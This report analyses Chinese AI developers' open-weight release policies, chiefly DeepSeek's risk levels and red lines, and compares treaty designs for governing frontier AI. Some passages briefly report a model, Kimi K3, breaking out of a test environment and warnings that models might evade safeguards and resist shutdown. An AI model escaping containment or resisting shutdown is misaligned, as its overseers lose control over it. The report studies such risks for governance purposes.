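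DeepSeek's policy treats publishing weights and offering a hosted service as separate decisions, each with its own risk assessment. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the website or API does not extend to the weights. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that the published weights don't include the online service's filters, so the company runs its tests without them on every model it plans to publish.

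DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. It separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to differs from one that deceives them unprompted. This distinction helps more with accidents than with crime, because criminals can retrain a model to change its tendencies.

For each of the four areas, the company then places the model in one of three levels by comparing it with other developers' models.

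| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval; DeepSeek considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, and the remaining risk must fall short of the red line by a margin of safety that the company records internally |

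DeepSeek's red lines mark the most risk it will accept. If a model is too close to one, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Reports differ on how strictly DeepSeek bars L3 releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* says that DeepSeek must not publish L3 weights without the margin from the red line, whereas 凤凰网科技 adds "in principle" in its summary. A Bulgarian translation of the same passage, on the news site Actualno, says only that the release may be stopped.

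DeepSeek has not closed any model and says it remains committed to open weights. Exame quotes the document as saying that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

The levels depend on how a model compares with other models, so a model can drop to a lower level without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model would be L1 at 55, L2 at 70 and L3 at 82. If DeepSeek withheld the model that scored 82 and a rival released an open-weight model that scored 85 some months later, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1.

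Like OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals, the levels are based on the assumption that a model adds little danger once a more dangerous one is public, so one careless release can loosen the conditions for every developer. An L1 model could also be quite dangerous, which the L1 safety assessments would have to detect.

The strictest condition may rarely apply. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by several months through most of 2026, and a DeepSeek model that trailed in all four areas would not be L3. A DeepSeek model would reach L3 sooner if the leading American developers slowed down, because the frontier it is compared with would advance more slowly. DeepSeek's policy would then partly address the usual worry about a pause, which is that a follower catches up and publishes what the leaders were holding back. It is uncertain whether DeepSeek would keep to the policy if it were close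 to taking the lead.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

An ethics committee of at least seven people, including a chair and two deputies, supervises the policy and must approve any L2 or L3 model before its weights are published. 刘 reports that its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so all the permanent members seem to work for DeepSeek, and some belong to teams whose job is to release models. The committee can also invite outside experts.

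Outsiders can check part of DeepSeek's work after a release. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights, run the tests without filters, and compare the results with those of the strongest open-weight model of the time. If DeepSeek had treated an obvious L2 model as L1, someone at Concordia or the UK institute could probably show it.

Outsiders can check much less about the margin of safety. According to press accounts of the policy, DeepSeek documents the margin internally and has no duty to show its analysis to a regulator or an auditor. In the passage that Actualno translates, the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on what DeepSeek calls emerging international discussion, so two honest committees could put the same model on different sides of the line. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights and sells access to it, outside testers see only the filtered version and can't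 tell whether the danger was real.

DeepSeek could answer such doubts by commissioning an outside assessment of the first model it places at L3, on the terms it gave Concordia in November. Liu doubts more generally that companies will enforce rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

### How much did Beijing have to do with it?

State pressure fits the November timing better than the other possible causes. Ding and Anderson describe the reduced cyber abilities as following the government's proposal, and the draft gave developers a specific reason to act. Chinese law lets companies export restricted technologies with a licence, but not banned ones. The draft would ban AI for cyberattacks on highly sensitive systems but only restrict tools for finding software flaws, which defenders also use. A developer whose model could do both would face less legal risk if it removed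 the ability to write attacks before publishing the model.

According to Actualno, another signal came in September, when China's cybersecurity standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get round their safeguards and resist being switched off. In early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, also said that China intended to build security measures into AI development. A year before Xi's speech, Singer and Sheehan had argued in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles between growth and control, depending on how strong the leadership believes the country's technology and economy to be. By that account, Kimi K3's success would itself have made tighter control more likely.

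The timing makes it hard to tell whether the draft led companies to limit their releases. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 two months before the draft appeared. Tencent released Hy4 within about six weeks after it, which is enough time to train a model to refuse some requests but hardly enough to filter its training data and retrain it. So if Tencent filtered the data, it began before the draft appeared. The Commerce Ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, though it doesn't name them. Tencent may therefore have known what the draft would require, or the ministry may have based the draft on what careful companies were already doing.

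DeepSeek's policy fits less well. None of the accounts describe it as using the ministry's thresholds, and it covers harmful manipulation, which is not a main concern of the export rules. But it requires a committee of at least seven members, the same minimum that China's 2023 trial measures on science and technology ethics review set for sensitive fields. I would guess that a lawyer who knew those measures helped draft the policy.

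Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a clampdown than dissidents using uncensored models, which people outside China often assume is Beijing's real fear. Anyone trying to reach many people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. In August, he noted that the government could stop releases but still had not stopped DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials presumably thought those risks acceptable.

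### Secrets and sales

The draft rules seem largely meant to protect intellectual property. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters as mainly serving this purpose, and quotes Xi as saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. The provision on foreign control follows a recent case in which Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 compares the listed technologies, which it says China now has and others want, to a family's core assets.

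Intellectual property might explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen's weights, but it can't explain what Tencent and Moonshot did. Making a model worse at hacking protects no secrets, because publishing its weights reveals the same architecture either way. None of the reports give intellectual property as a reason for DeepSeek's policy. The government's exceptions are also evidence against this explanation, since a ministry concerned mainly about secrets would not offer automatic licences to make them public.

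Commercial interest is harder to dismiss. Inc. Russia observes that when DeepSeek published its R1 model under a permissive licence, other cloud providers could offer it without involving DeepSeek. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of a better model, business customers who want it have to use DeepSeek's own service. Alibaba's interest is even clearer, because it runs a large cloud business. The draft rules would strengthen this incentive, since they would require a licence, even if an automatic one, for publishing weights but not for selling access abroad.

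Webster notes that openness brought Chinese start-ups attention, talent and investors when they lacked the chips to serve many users themselves. A company that is already famous gains less from this. DeepSeek may also have new investors to satisfy. In a headline on 19 November, Yicai asked whether a very large funding round had closed and put the number of investors at 31, with the founder still in control.

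Developers have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold frontier models, which are the most dangerous to publish and the most valuable to keep. The two motives would lead to different decisions in a few cases, which would make good tests. If DeepSeek built the world's best model for writing and mathematics, but it was L1 in all four risk areas, the company could publish it under the policy, so keeping it closed would suggest a commercial motive. If DeepSeek withheld a specialised model that hardly anybody would pay for, that would suggest that its safety motive was sincere.

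Profit doesn't explain the weaker hacking skills either. Some customers are security companies that pay for those skills, so a model without them loses a selling point. Tencent and Moonshot may have hoped to make up for this with better defensive abilities, which Ding and Anderson also report.

### Did the developers themselves become worried?

By the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers had more reason to worry about what their models could do. Kimi K3 had broken out of a testing environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not attack anyone else's website. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In November Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible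 to do harm".

Yao used to work for OpenAI and, unsurprisingly, talks like his former colleagues. But his explanation, unlike the government's draft, fits the fact that Z.ai had already acted in August because of GLM-5.3's cyber skills. A developer that drew its own conclusions from its own tests would do roughly the same.

DeepSeek was interested in frontier risks before it adopted its policy. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had tested its models internally for these risks. DeepSeek published nothing about the tests at the time.

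One reason for scepticism is that Chinese developers had released hundreds of models with little sign of concern. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, of which 3.6%, or about 31, came with published safety test results. However, the 3.6% would not include models with unpublished tests, such as DeepSeek's. Most of the 857 were also probably too weak to do serious harm, so it isn't surprising if developers limited releases only when their models became good enough to need it.

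Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing cyberattack material from training data balanced cost and effectiveness well but was not perfect. A developer that was very frightened of its own model would withhold the weights, but Tencent and Moonshot seem to have chosen a less expensive precaution.

### Borrowing from abroad

Foreign criticism of DeepSeek was strong well before it published its policy. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* faulted the company for releasing its V3.2 model without mentioning safety tests. The article said V3.2 was probably not dangerous, but that skipping the tests, if DeepSeek had done so, was "extremely irresponsible". It added that such conduct helped those in America who wanted to cut corners or tighten chip controls. DeepSeek took another year to publish a policy, so criticism alone did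 not make it act quickly.

In September 2026 a US congressman also appealed directly to Chinese developers to slow down, and they reportedly did not answer. We shouldn't infer much from their silence. A Chinese company that publicly agreed to an American politician's request would have trouble justifying it at home, especially while Washington was restricting its access to chips. We would also expect silence from a company that was quietly preparing its own limits.

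Foreign ideas are easier to find in the wording. "Systemic risk" is a term from the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice lists four risks for developers to assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek lists the same four, but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the Code, developers should also allow a margin of safety when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. DeepSeek itself credits international discussion for its red lines.

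DeepSeek may have used the Code's language because it admired the Code or because it was being prudent. The European Commission had put questions to Chinese companies that year, and a developer outside the Code would find it useful to have a policy in the Code's terms to send in reply. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek sent its policy to the Commission.

American companies were also setting an example. 刘 discusses the policy alongside OpenAI's November account of pausing training to meet its safety standards and Anthropic's decision to postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January. Chinese companies afraid of falling behind are more likely to be persuaded by a rival's delay than by its advice.

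Some of the relevant ideas came from within China. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment observed that concern about risk there was growing along with the models' abilities. That September, tech360.tv reported that an update to China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that open-sourcing would spread a model's flaws, complicate repairs, and make it "easier for criminals to train ‘malicious models’". Because ideas have moved both into and out of China, it is difficult to say which country a safety norm came from.

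I think the developers acted when they did because their models had become capable enough to alarm several parties at once, including the ministry and some of their own staff. That would explain why Z.ai moved before the draft and Tencent after it. The export rules then made the cyber cuts more urgent, and DeepSeek took much of its language from European texts. I put less weight on secrecy as an explanation, except in the draft itself. Alibaba's motive may well have been commercial, since it has good reason to sell access and no safety rationale for keeping Qwen closed has become public.

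### Reaching developers outside Western agreements

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot limited their releases without signing the EU Code or the Seoul commitments. A Western government that looked only at signatures would have missed this, and giving up on these developers would have been a mistake. Three things plausibly influenced them: Chinese rules, their wish to keep the European market, and public evidence of danger. Western governments control only access to that market, and the evidence helps most when it comes from people the developers trust.

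The developers' restraint could be reversed. DeepSeek is not yet known to have withheld a model under its policy, and a company can change a policy it wrote on its own, as Anthropic did. The government could also decide that open models serve it better than caution. Either decision could end the limits without breaking a treaty, and foreign governments would have no right to complain.

Limits at a few companies also don't stop the supply of open models. Inc. Russia points out that customers who must keep confidential data on their own machines can switch from DeepSeek to open models from Moonshot or others. Hackers can do the same. If one of those developers published a stronger model, DeepSeek's own levels would again allow it to follow.

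## How can an international agreement work without every developer?

A treaty between states would be harder to reverse than a company's own policy, because a government would usually have to give notice before leaving and answer to the other members. But a treaty on frontier AI is unlikely to start with every state that matters, and some may never join. Older treaties have had the same problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with states that stayed out and paid poorer ones to join. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 has no penalty for outsiders, and its supporters have relied mainly on publicity. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

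### The ozone treaty and its outsiders

A non-party measure is a treaty provision on dealings with states that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol's non-party measure is Article 4. The current text, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, required each member to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also had to stop importing listed products that contained the chemicals, and to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. An earlier version, also published by UNEP, banned exports to non-parties only for developing-country members, so the parties tightened the measure over time.

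An outsider therefore lost more suppliers and customers with each state that joined. In the earlier example of ten developers, an outsider lost 2.5 units by joining. Suppose that every member also refuses to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.5 units for each refusal. With four members, an outsider loses 2 units by staying out, so it still doesn't join. With six it loses 3, so it joins, and the rest then have even more reason to follow. A trade measure like this does little until membership passes a tipping point. The Protocol took effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so outsiders faced a large bloc from the start.

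Article 4 also contains two refinements that an AI treaty could borrow. First, a meeting of the parties can exempt an outsider that obeys the controls and reports its data, so the penalty depends on a state's conduct as well as whether it has signed. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists a decision on applying this exemption to Colombia. Second, a member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical alone.

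The trade threat alone would have been hard on poor countries, which had done little to cause the damage. The Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by richer members, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both held out for such help. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in support.

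The Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and according to a UN-backed scientific assessment from 2022, the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

It is harder to say how much Article 4 contributed, because the fund, the trade threat and commercial substitutes for the chemicals all arrived within a few years of each other. Barrett, whose model predicts that treaties like this stay small, has given the trade restrictions much of the credit for the exception. Members seldom had to apply them, which could mean that the threat worked or that nearly everyone would have joined anyway. Some wider evidence supports Barrett. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a study which found that most treaties had failed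 to produce their intended effects, but that those on trade or finance with enforcement mechanisms had done better.

### The landmine treaty and its outsiders

The Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Its membership peaked at about 165 in 2025. Members may still trade with mine producers in everything except mines, so a state that stays out suffers little beyond damage to its reputation.

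Civil-society researchers try to put pressure on governments that stay outside a treaty. Since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published the *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report that covers every country, whether or not it has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The report describes the production, export and use of mines even by governments that would never admit an inspector.

The results are mixed. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. According to the *Monitor*, more than fifty states once produced antipersonnel mines and only about a dozen still do, and the open trade in them has almost ended. Not all of that is due to the Convention, since the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell to roughly 3,500 in 2013 but rose to about 6,300 in 2024.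 That number depends heavily on where there are wars and on armed groups that build their own mines, so it is a poor measure of the treaty's effect.

More discouragingly, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Convention between December 2025 and February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. The United States, another outsider, had agreed in November 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member. Publicity had not restrained Russia, and Russia's conduct then drove the five states out. An AI treaty could lose members in the same way if a neighbour or rival outside it pulled ahead.

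Non-state armed groups cannot sign treaties between states. Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has offered them a Deed of Commitment, in which they renounce antipersonnel mines and agree to let Geneva Call check that they comply. The canton of Geneva keeps the signed copies. More than fifty groups have signed, and at least some have acted on it. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed about 20,000 stockpiled mines between 2006 and 2019. Groups that want foreign recognition have the most reason to sign, so the deed probably attracts signatories that are easier to persuade, as company pledges do.

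A developer whose government stays out of an AI treaty cannot join it, much like the armed groups that Geneva Call works with. If China stayed out, DeepSeek could still sign a separate pledge, leave it with a neutral custodian and let outside testers check its models. It has already paid Concordia AI for one assessment on fairly strict terms. Beijing would have to tolerate the arrangement, though, and it might well object to a foreign body making agreements directly with Chinese companies, as Turkey did when Geneva Call dealt with the Kurdish PKK. Even this method cannot reach people who download and alter open weights, because Geneva Call relies on commanders who can give orders, and nobody has that authority over downloaders.

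### A file is not a chemical

Both precedents concern physical goods. Customs officers can stop cylinders of a chemical at a border, but model weights can be sent over the internet. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 take up about 320 gigabytes, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in about 43 minutes.

A trade ban on chemicals also continues to have an effect over time, because refrigerators leak and factories need fresh supplies. A smuggled shipment of refrigerant supplies only whoever receives it, and only until it runs out. Model weights don't wear out and can be copied, so a single leaked copy can supply everyone permanently.

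Air monitoring can reveal violations of the ozone treaty, but no measuring station can detect someone running a downloaded AI model in a private building. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant, were rising again. They later used measurements from stations in Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Even under the ozone treaty, goods made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them were hard to restrict. Article 4 required the parties to decide by 1994 whether they could feasibly ban such goods from non-parties, and they concluded that they could not. Much of what AI produces is similar. When an outsider's model writes part of a program, the program does not contain the model, and its buyer may be unable to tell who or what wrote it.

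The strictest AI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), concedes that it is not feasible to stop people from using weights already released. It would ban further training on older models only above 10²³ FLOP. That would hold back attempts to make an old model much more capable, but people could still strip out its safeguards, which takes minutes.

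So the AI proposals mostly apply the trade measure to chips, which resemble the ozone chemicals in more ways. They are physical, they go out of date, and few companies can make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip, so a rule covering only those would not affect ordinary computers. But like today's export controls, it would do little about models that people have already copied.

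### Three proposals

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the largest training runs and check whether states enforced them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He models this export rule on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states without international safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would track chips through a registry and audit a random sample of them. The registry could start with reports from only six companies.

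They could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. A chip diverted from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late, because light needs about 27 milliseconds to travel 8,000 kilometres. Belfield puts the delay at only a few microseconds, so the method is more practical than he suggests.

The conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of every model above a compute threshold, at intervals during training. A network of national AI safety institutes would carry out the audits. The treaty is "conditional" because development could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case governments would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set the threshold, for which earlier proposals reviewed in the paper range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

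Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what the largest Chinese models have used, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), or the equivalent, into monitored sites. The limit is sixteen because that many H100s, at full speed, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

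| | Belfield's chip agreement | Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Regulate frontier training to the agency's standards and track chips | Audit models above a threshold and pause those that are too risky | Ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and put large chip clusters under monitoring |
| Benefit of joining | Access to the most advanced chips | Not fixed; shared benefits and trade seen as most promising | Use of supervised chips, technical help and cost-sharing |
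| Cost of staying out | No large purchases of those chips | None in the treaty's provisions | No chips, import bans on AI services, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Verification | Chip registry, random audits, location checks | Audits of models and companies, reports from cloud providers, inspections | Inspectors at chip sites, intelligence sharing, whistleblowers, inspections at 24 hours' notice |
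| Exit | No procedure; access depends on continued compliance | No procedure | Twelve months' notice, and the state must give up or disable its large clusters |

Another proposal could fill the gap in the middle column. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager and others have suggested an international organisation that certifies states. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This is the closest AI proposal to Article 4 because every member would have to help impose the penalty. Like Article 4, it would become more effective as membership grows.

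The proposals also differ on China. Belfield thinks his proposed agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because existing chip controls exclude it. Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. MIRI's draft starts with those two countries, each with a veto.

In a post about states that don't join an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects them to do harm even if they never build a dangerous system. Members have to spend money monitoring them, which is a particular burden for small countries. Companies in nonmember states can undercut members' companies that bear the cost of safety. Researchers may move to those states, and a member that wants to cheat can hide forbidden work there. The team mainly proposes making it attractive and cheap to join. The large economies would pay for most of the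 early monitoring, and poorer members could use the coalition's chips for approved purposes.

### Would a chip ban hold?

A chip ban gives outsiders a strong reason to smuggle chips or make their own. Belfield replied in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling relatively small and that independent production was years if not decades away, but both replies look weaker now.

A number of smuggled chips that is trivial in the world market can still matter for a rule about single training runs. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the $160 million smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up could have supplied about 5,000 H100s. If someone gathered those chips in one place and ran them at 40% of their rated speed, they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's ban in about six days and match the largest known Chinese training runs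 in about four months.

China is the obvious rival supplier, and DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips. If an agreement left China out, other outsiders could buy from Huawei too, so every improvement in Huawei's products would weaken the agreement. If China joined, it would help enforce the agreement instead. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged, nobody outside could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That argument is persuasive for the near future, but only because it assumes that China and the United States have already agreed to join, which is the hardest part to negotiate.

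Better algorithms weaken a chip ban too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² FLOP, which the sixteen chips that anyone may own unmonitored could perform in a week. They therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware, though they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

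### Coercion and privilege

States outside an agreement may reasonably ask who gave its members the right to punish them. Belfield admits that critics could see his plan, like the NPT, as unfairly letting only some states have a dangerous capability. He expects resentment from large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He replies that America's export controls already deny chips to China and affect the whole market, and that his plan would at least give an excluded country a way to regain access.

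That is a fair defence when the comparison is with the status quo, but a state like Saudi Arabia, which could otherwise buy chips under licence, has less reason to be pleased. The states with the most advanced AI would also largely write the standards for membership. Colombia's exemption under the ozone treaty suggests a partial remedy, which is to exempt any state whose developers meet the standards. A government could then avoid the penalty without endorsing an institution it distrusted. Scher and colleagues propose something like this for Taiwan, which accepts nuclear inspections although it is not a party to the NPT.

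MIRI's draft has a greater imbalance. The United States and China would have to approve each monitored training run, and either could veto a decision by the technical staff. MIRI replies that these two countries have most of the power over AI anyway and that others could join the council later. The draft would also severely restrict its two leaders, whereas the NPT let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Even so, countries that will never build a frontier model have little reason to welcome permanent supervision by the United States and China, which have already built them.

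### Escalation

MIRI's draft would allow measures more drastic than denying a state chips, such as bombing its data centre. If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy the site, generally after trying sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that took one of these "Protective Actions" would have to publish its reasons and state when it would stop, and could not use the action to seize territory or change a regime.

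Scher and colleagues defend writing this down. They argue that states would be tempted to attack such a project anyway, and that explicit conditions make the threat more credible and harder to abuse. But the promise not to retaliate would bind only members. An outsider could still retaliate, and it might have nuclear weapons. The council reviews each attack to guard against abuse, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

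The draft accepts these dangers on the premise that a single failure would be fatal. The NPT has 191 parties, but three states that never signed it and North Korea, which left, have acquired nuclear weapons. Many people count that as a success, but four failures in half a century would be disastrous for a treaty whose members believed the first could end human life. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous should find the draft's risk of war harder to justify, and might prefer Belfield's agreement even though some development would escape it.

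### Leaving because of an outsider

A member might want to leave a treaty because a state outside it is catching up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement among the NATO countries and China, and an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, to give members time to respond before the outsider catches up. In a sample of 86 international agreements, only about 28% had a notice period that short or shorter.

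MIRI's twelve months would leave a member bound for eight months after such a centre opened. Even then, the member couldn't race, because it would already have had to hand over or disable its own large clusters. Finke lets members leave in time to compete because he assumes that they can't reliably stop the outsider. MIRI assumes that they can, by force if necessary, and makes leaving nearly useless so that nobody starts a race. But if leaving is easy and each member knows that the others could be racing again in four months, it may begin to prepare before there is any outsider to fear.

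Finke quotes the 1969 convention on the law of treaties, under which members of a treaty with no exit clause can generally withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. As the conditional treaty stands, governments might have to argue in the middle of a crisis about whether such a change justified withdrawal.

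### Where diplomacy stands

None of these drafts is under negotiation. What governments have so far is a handful of appeals, proposals and talks.

| Initiative | Who has joined | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call (September 2026) | 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch | No |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | The two governments | It provides for talks and an incident channel, with no limits on AI |
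| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Governments including Finland, researchers and AI companies | It is a pledge |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | No members; still a proposal | No |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | No official list of members in June 2026 | No; it had no charter in June 2026 |

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked developers for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre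 compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

The official announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, though some accounts say 22 countries signed. There are two more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa also signed. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. So none of the eleven developers in this report's table of signatories is headquartered in a country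 whose own leader signed.

The signatories still have some influence over chips. The Netherlands is among them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government supported an agreement like Belfield's, it could help enforce the agreement against states with much larger AI industries. But in practice it would need American cooperation, and the call contains nothing about withholding chips from anyone.

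Finland, Estonia and Latvia all signed the call within a year of leaving the Mine Ban Convention. This shows that even governments that favour international rules in general will leave a particular treaty when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it.

The sponsors have not settled where the new body should sit. Stubb prefers something like the IAEA within the UN but is open to other options, so that people don't reject the idea just because it involves the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre would also like the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 to take it up. These smaller groups could move faster, but China is not in the G7.

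The comparison with the IAEA also implies a long wait. Belfield recounts that the agency was founded in 1957, but states agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have a standard inspection agreement in about 2040. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the call on similar grounds. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the American government could already use existing laws against the leading companies. He is right about the companies with business or assets in those places, but existing laws won't do much about a developer that has neither. Governments can also enforce existing laws while they negotiate an agreement.

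Four days after the launch, following a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. It includes the two governments whose absence most weakens the Finnish and Norwegian call. The channel could help in an emergency, and repeated contact might make a treaty easier to negotiate, but neither country has accepted a limit on what its developers may train.

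*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November Finland joined other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies in the Paris declaration. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The September call had asked for both measures, among others, but it wanted testing to be mandatory, which is stronger than a pledge to test.

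Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI is at an earlier stage. Several civil-society groups asked EU leaders to back it in an open letter that Uuk summarises. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and was once chaired by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. That board's standards are not legally binding, but members promise to carry them out and review one another's progress. If the AI board worked the same way, it would put pressure on members that lagged behind but have little influence over states outside it. The European Commission is also seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk relays.

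In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare its design with fourteen other bodies and texts on AI. The design lets any sovereign state join, whatever its values, and gives priority to spreading AI to countries that lack it. Western-led bodies more often require shared values and concentrate on rights and safety. On a five-point scale of how fully each is set up to operate, the Chinese organisation scored one in June 2026, when it had a name, a host city and a purpose but no charter, budget or voting rules.

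The contrast with Western bodies is partly due to the method. Guey and colleagues subtract the emphasis on safety and rights from the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, so a text that strongly emphasizes both scores near the middle. They also compare a founding statement with finished laws, as they acknowledge. China's action plan does list "safety and controllability" among its principles.

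An organisation that any state can join without further conditions may attract members easily, especially if it offers them access to models and training. That access would be an incentive to join, like the ozone treaty's fund, but the organisation would impose no duties or trade ban. If it later made access depend on safety tests, it could reach developers and governments that distrust a Western agreement.

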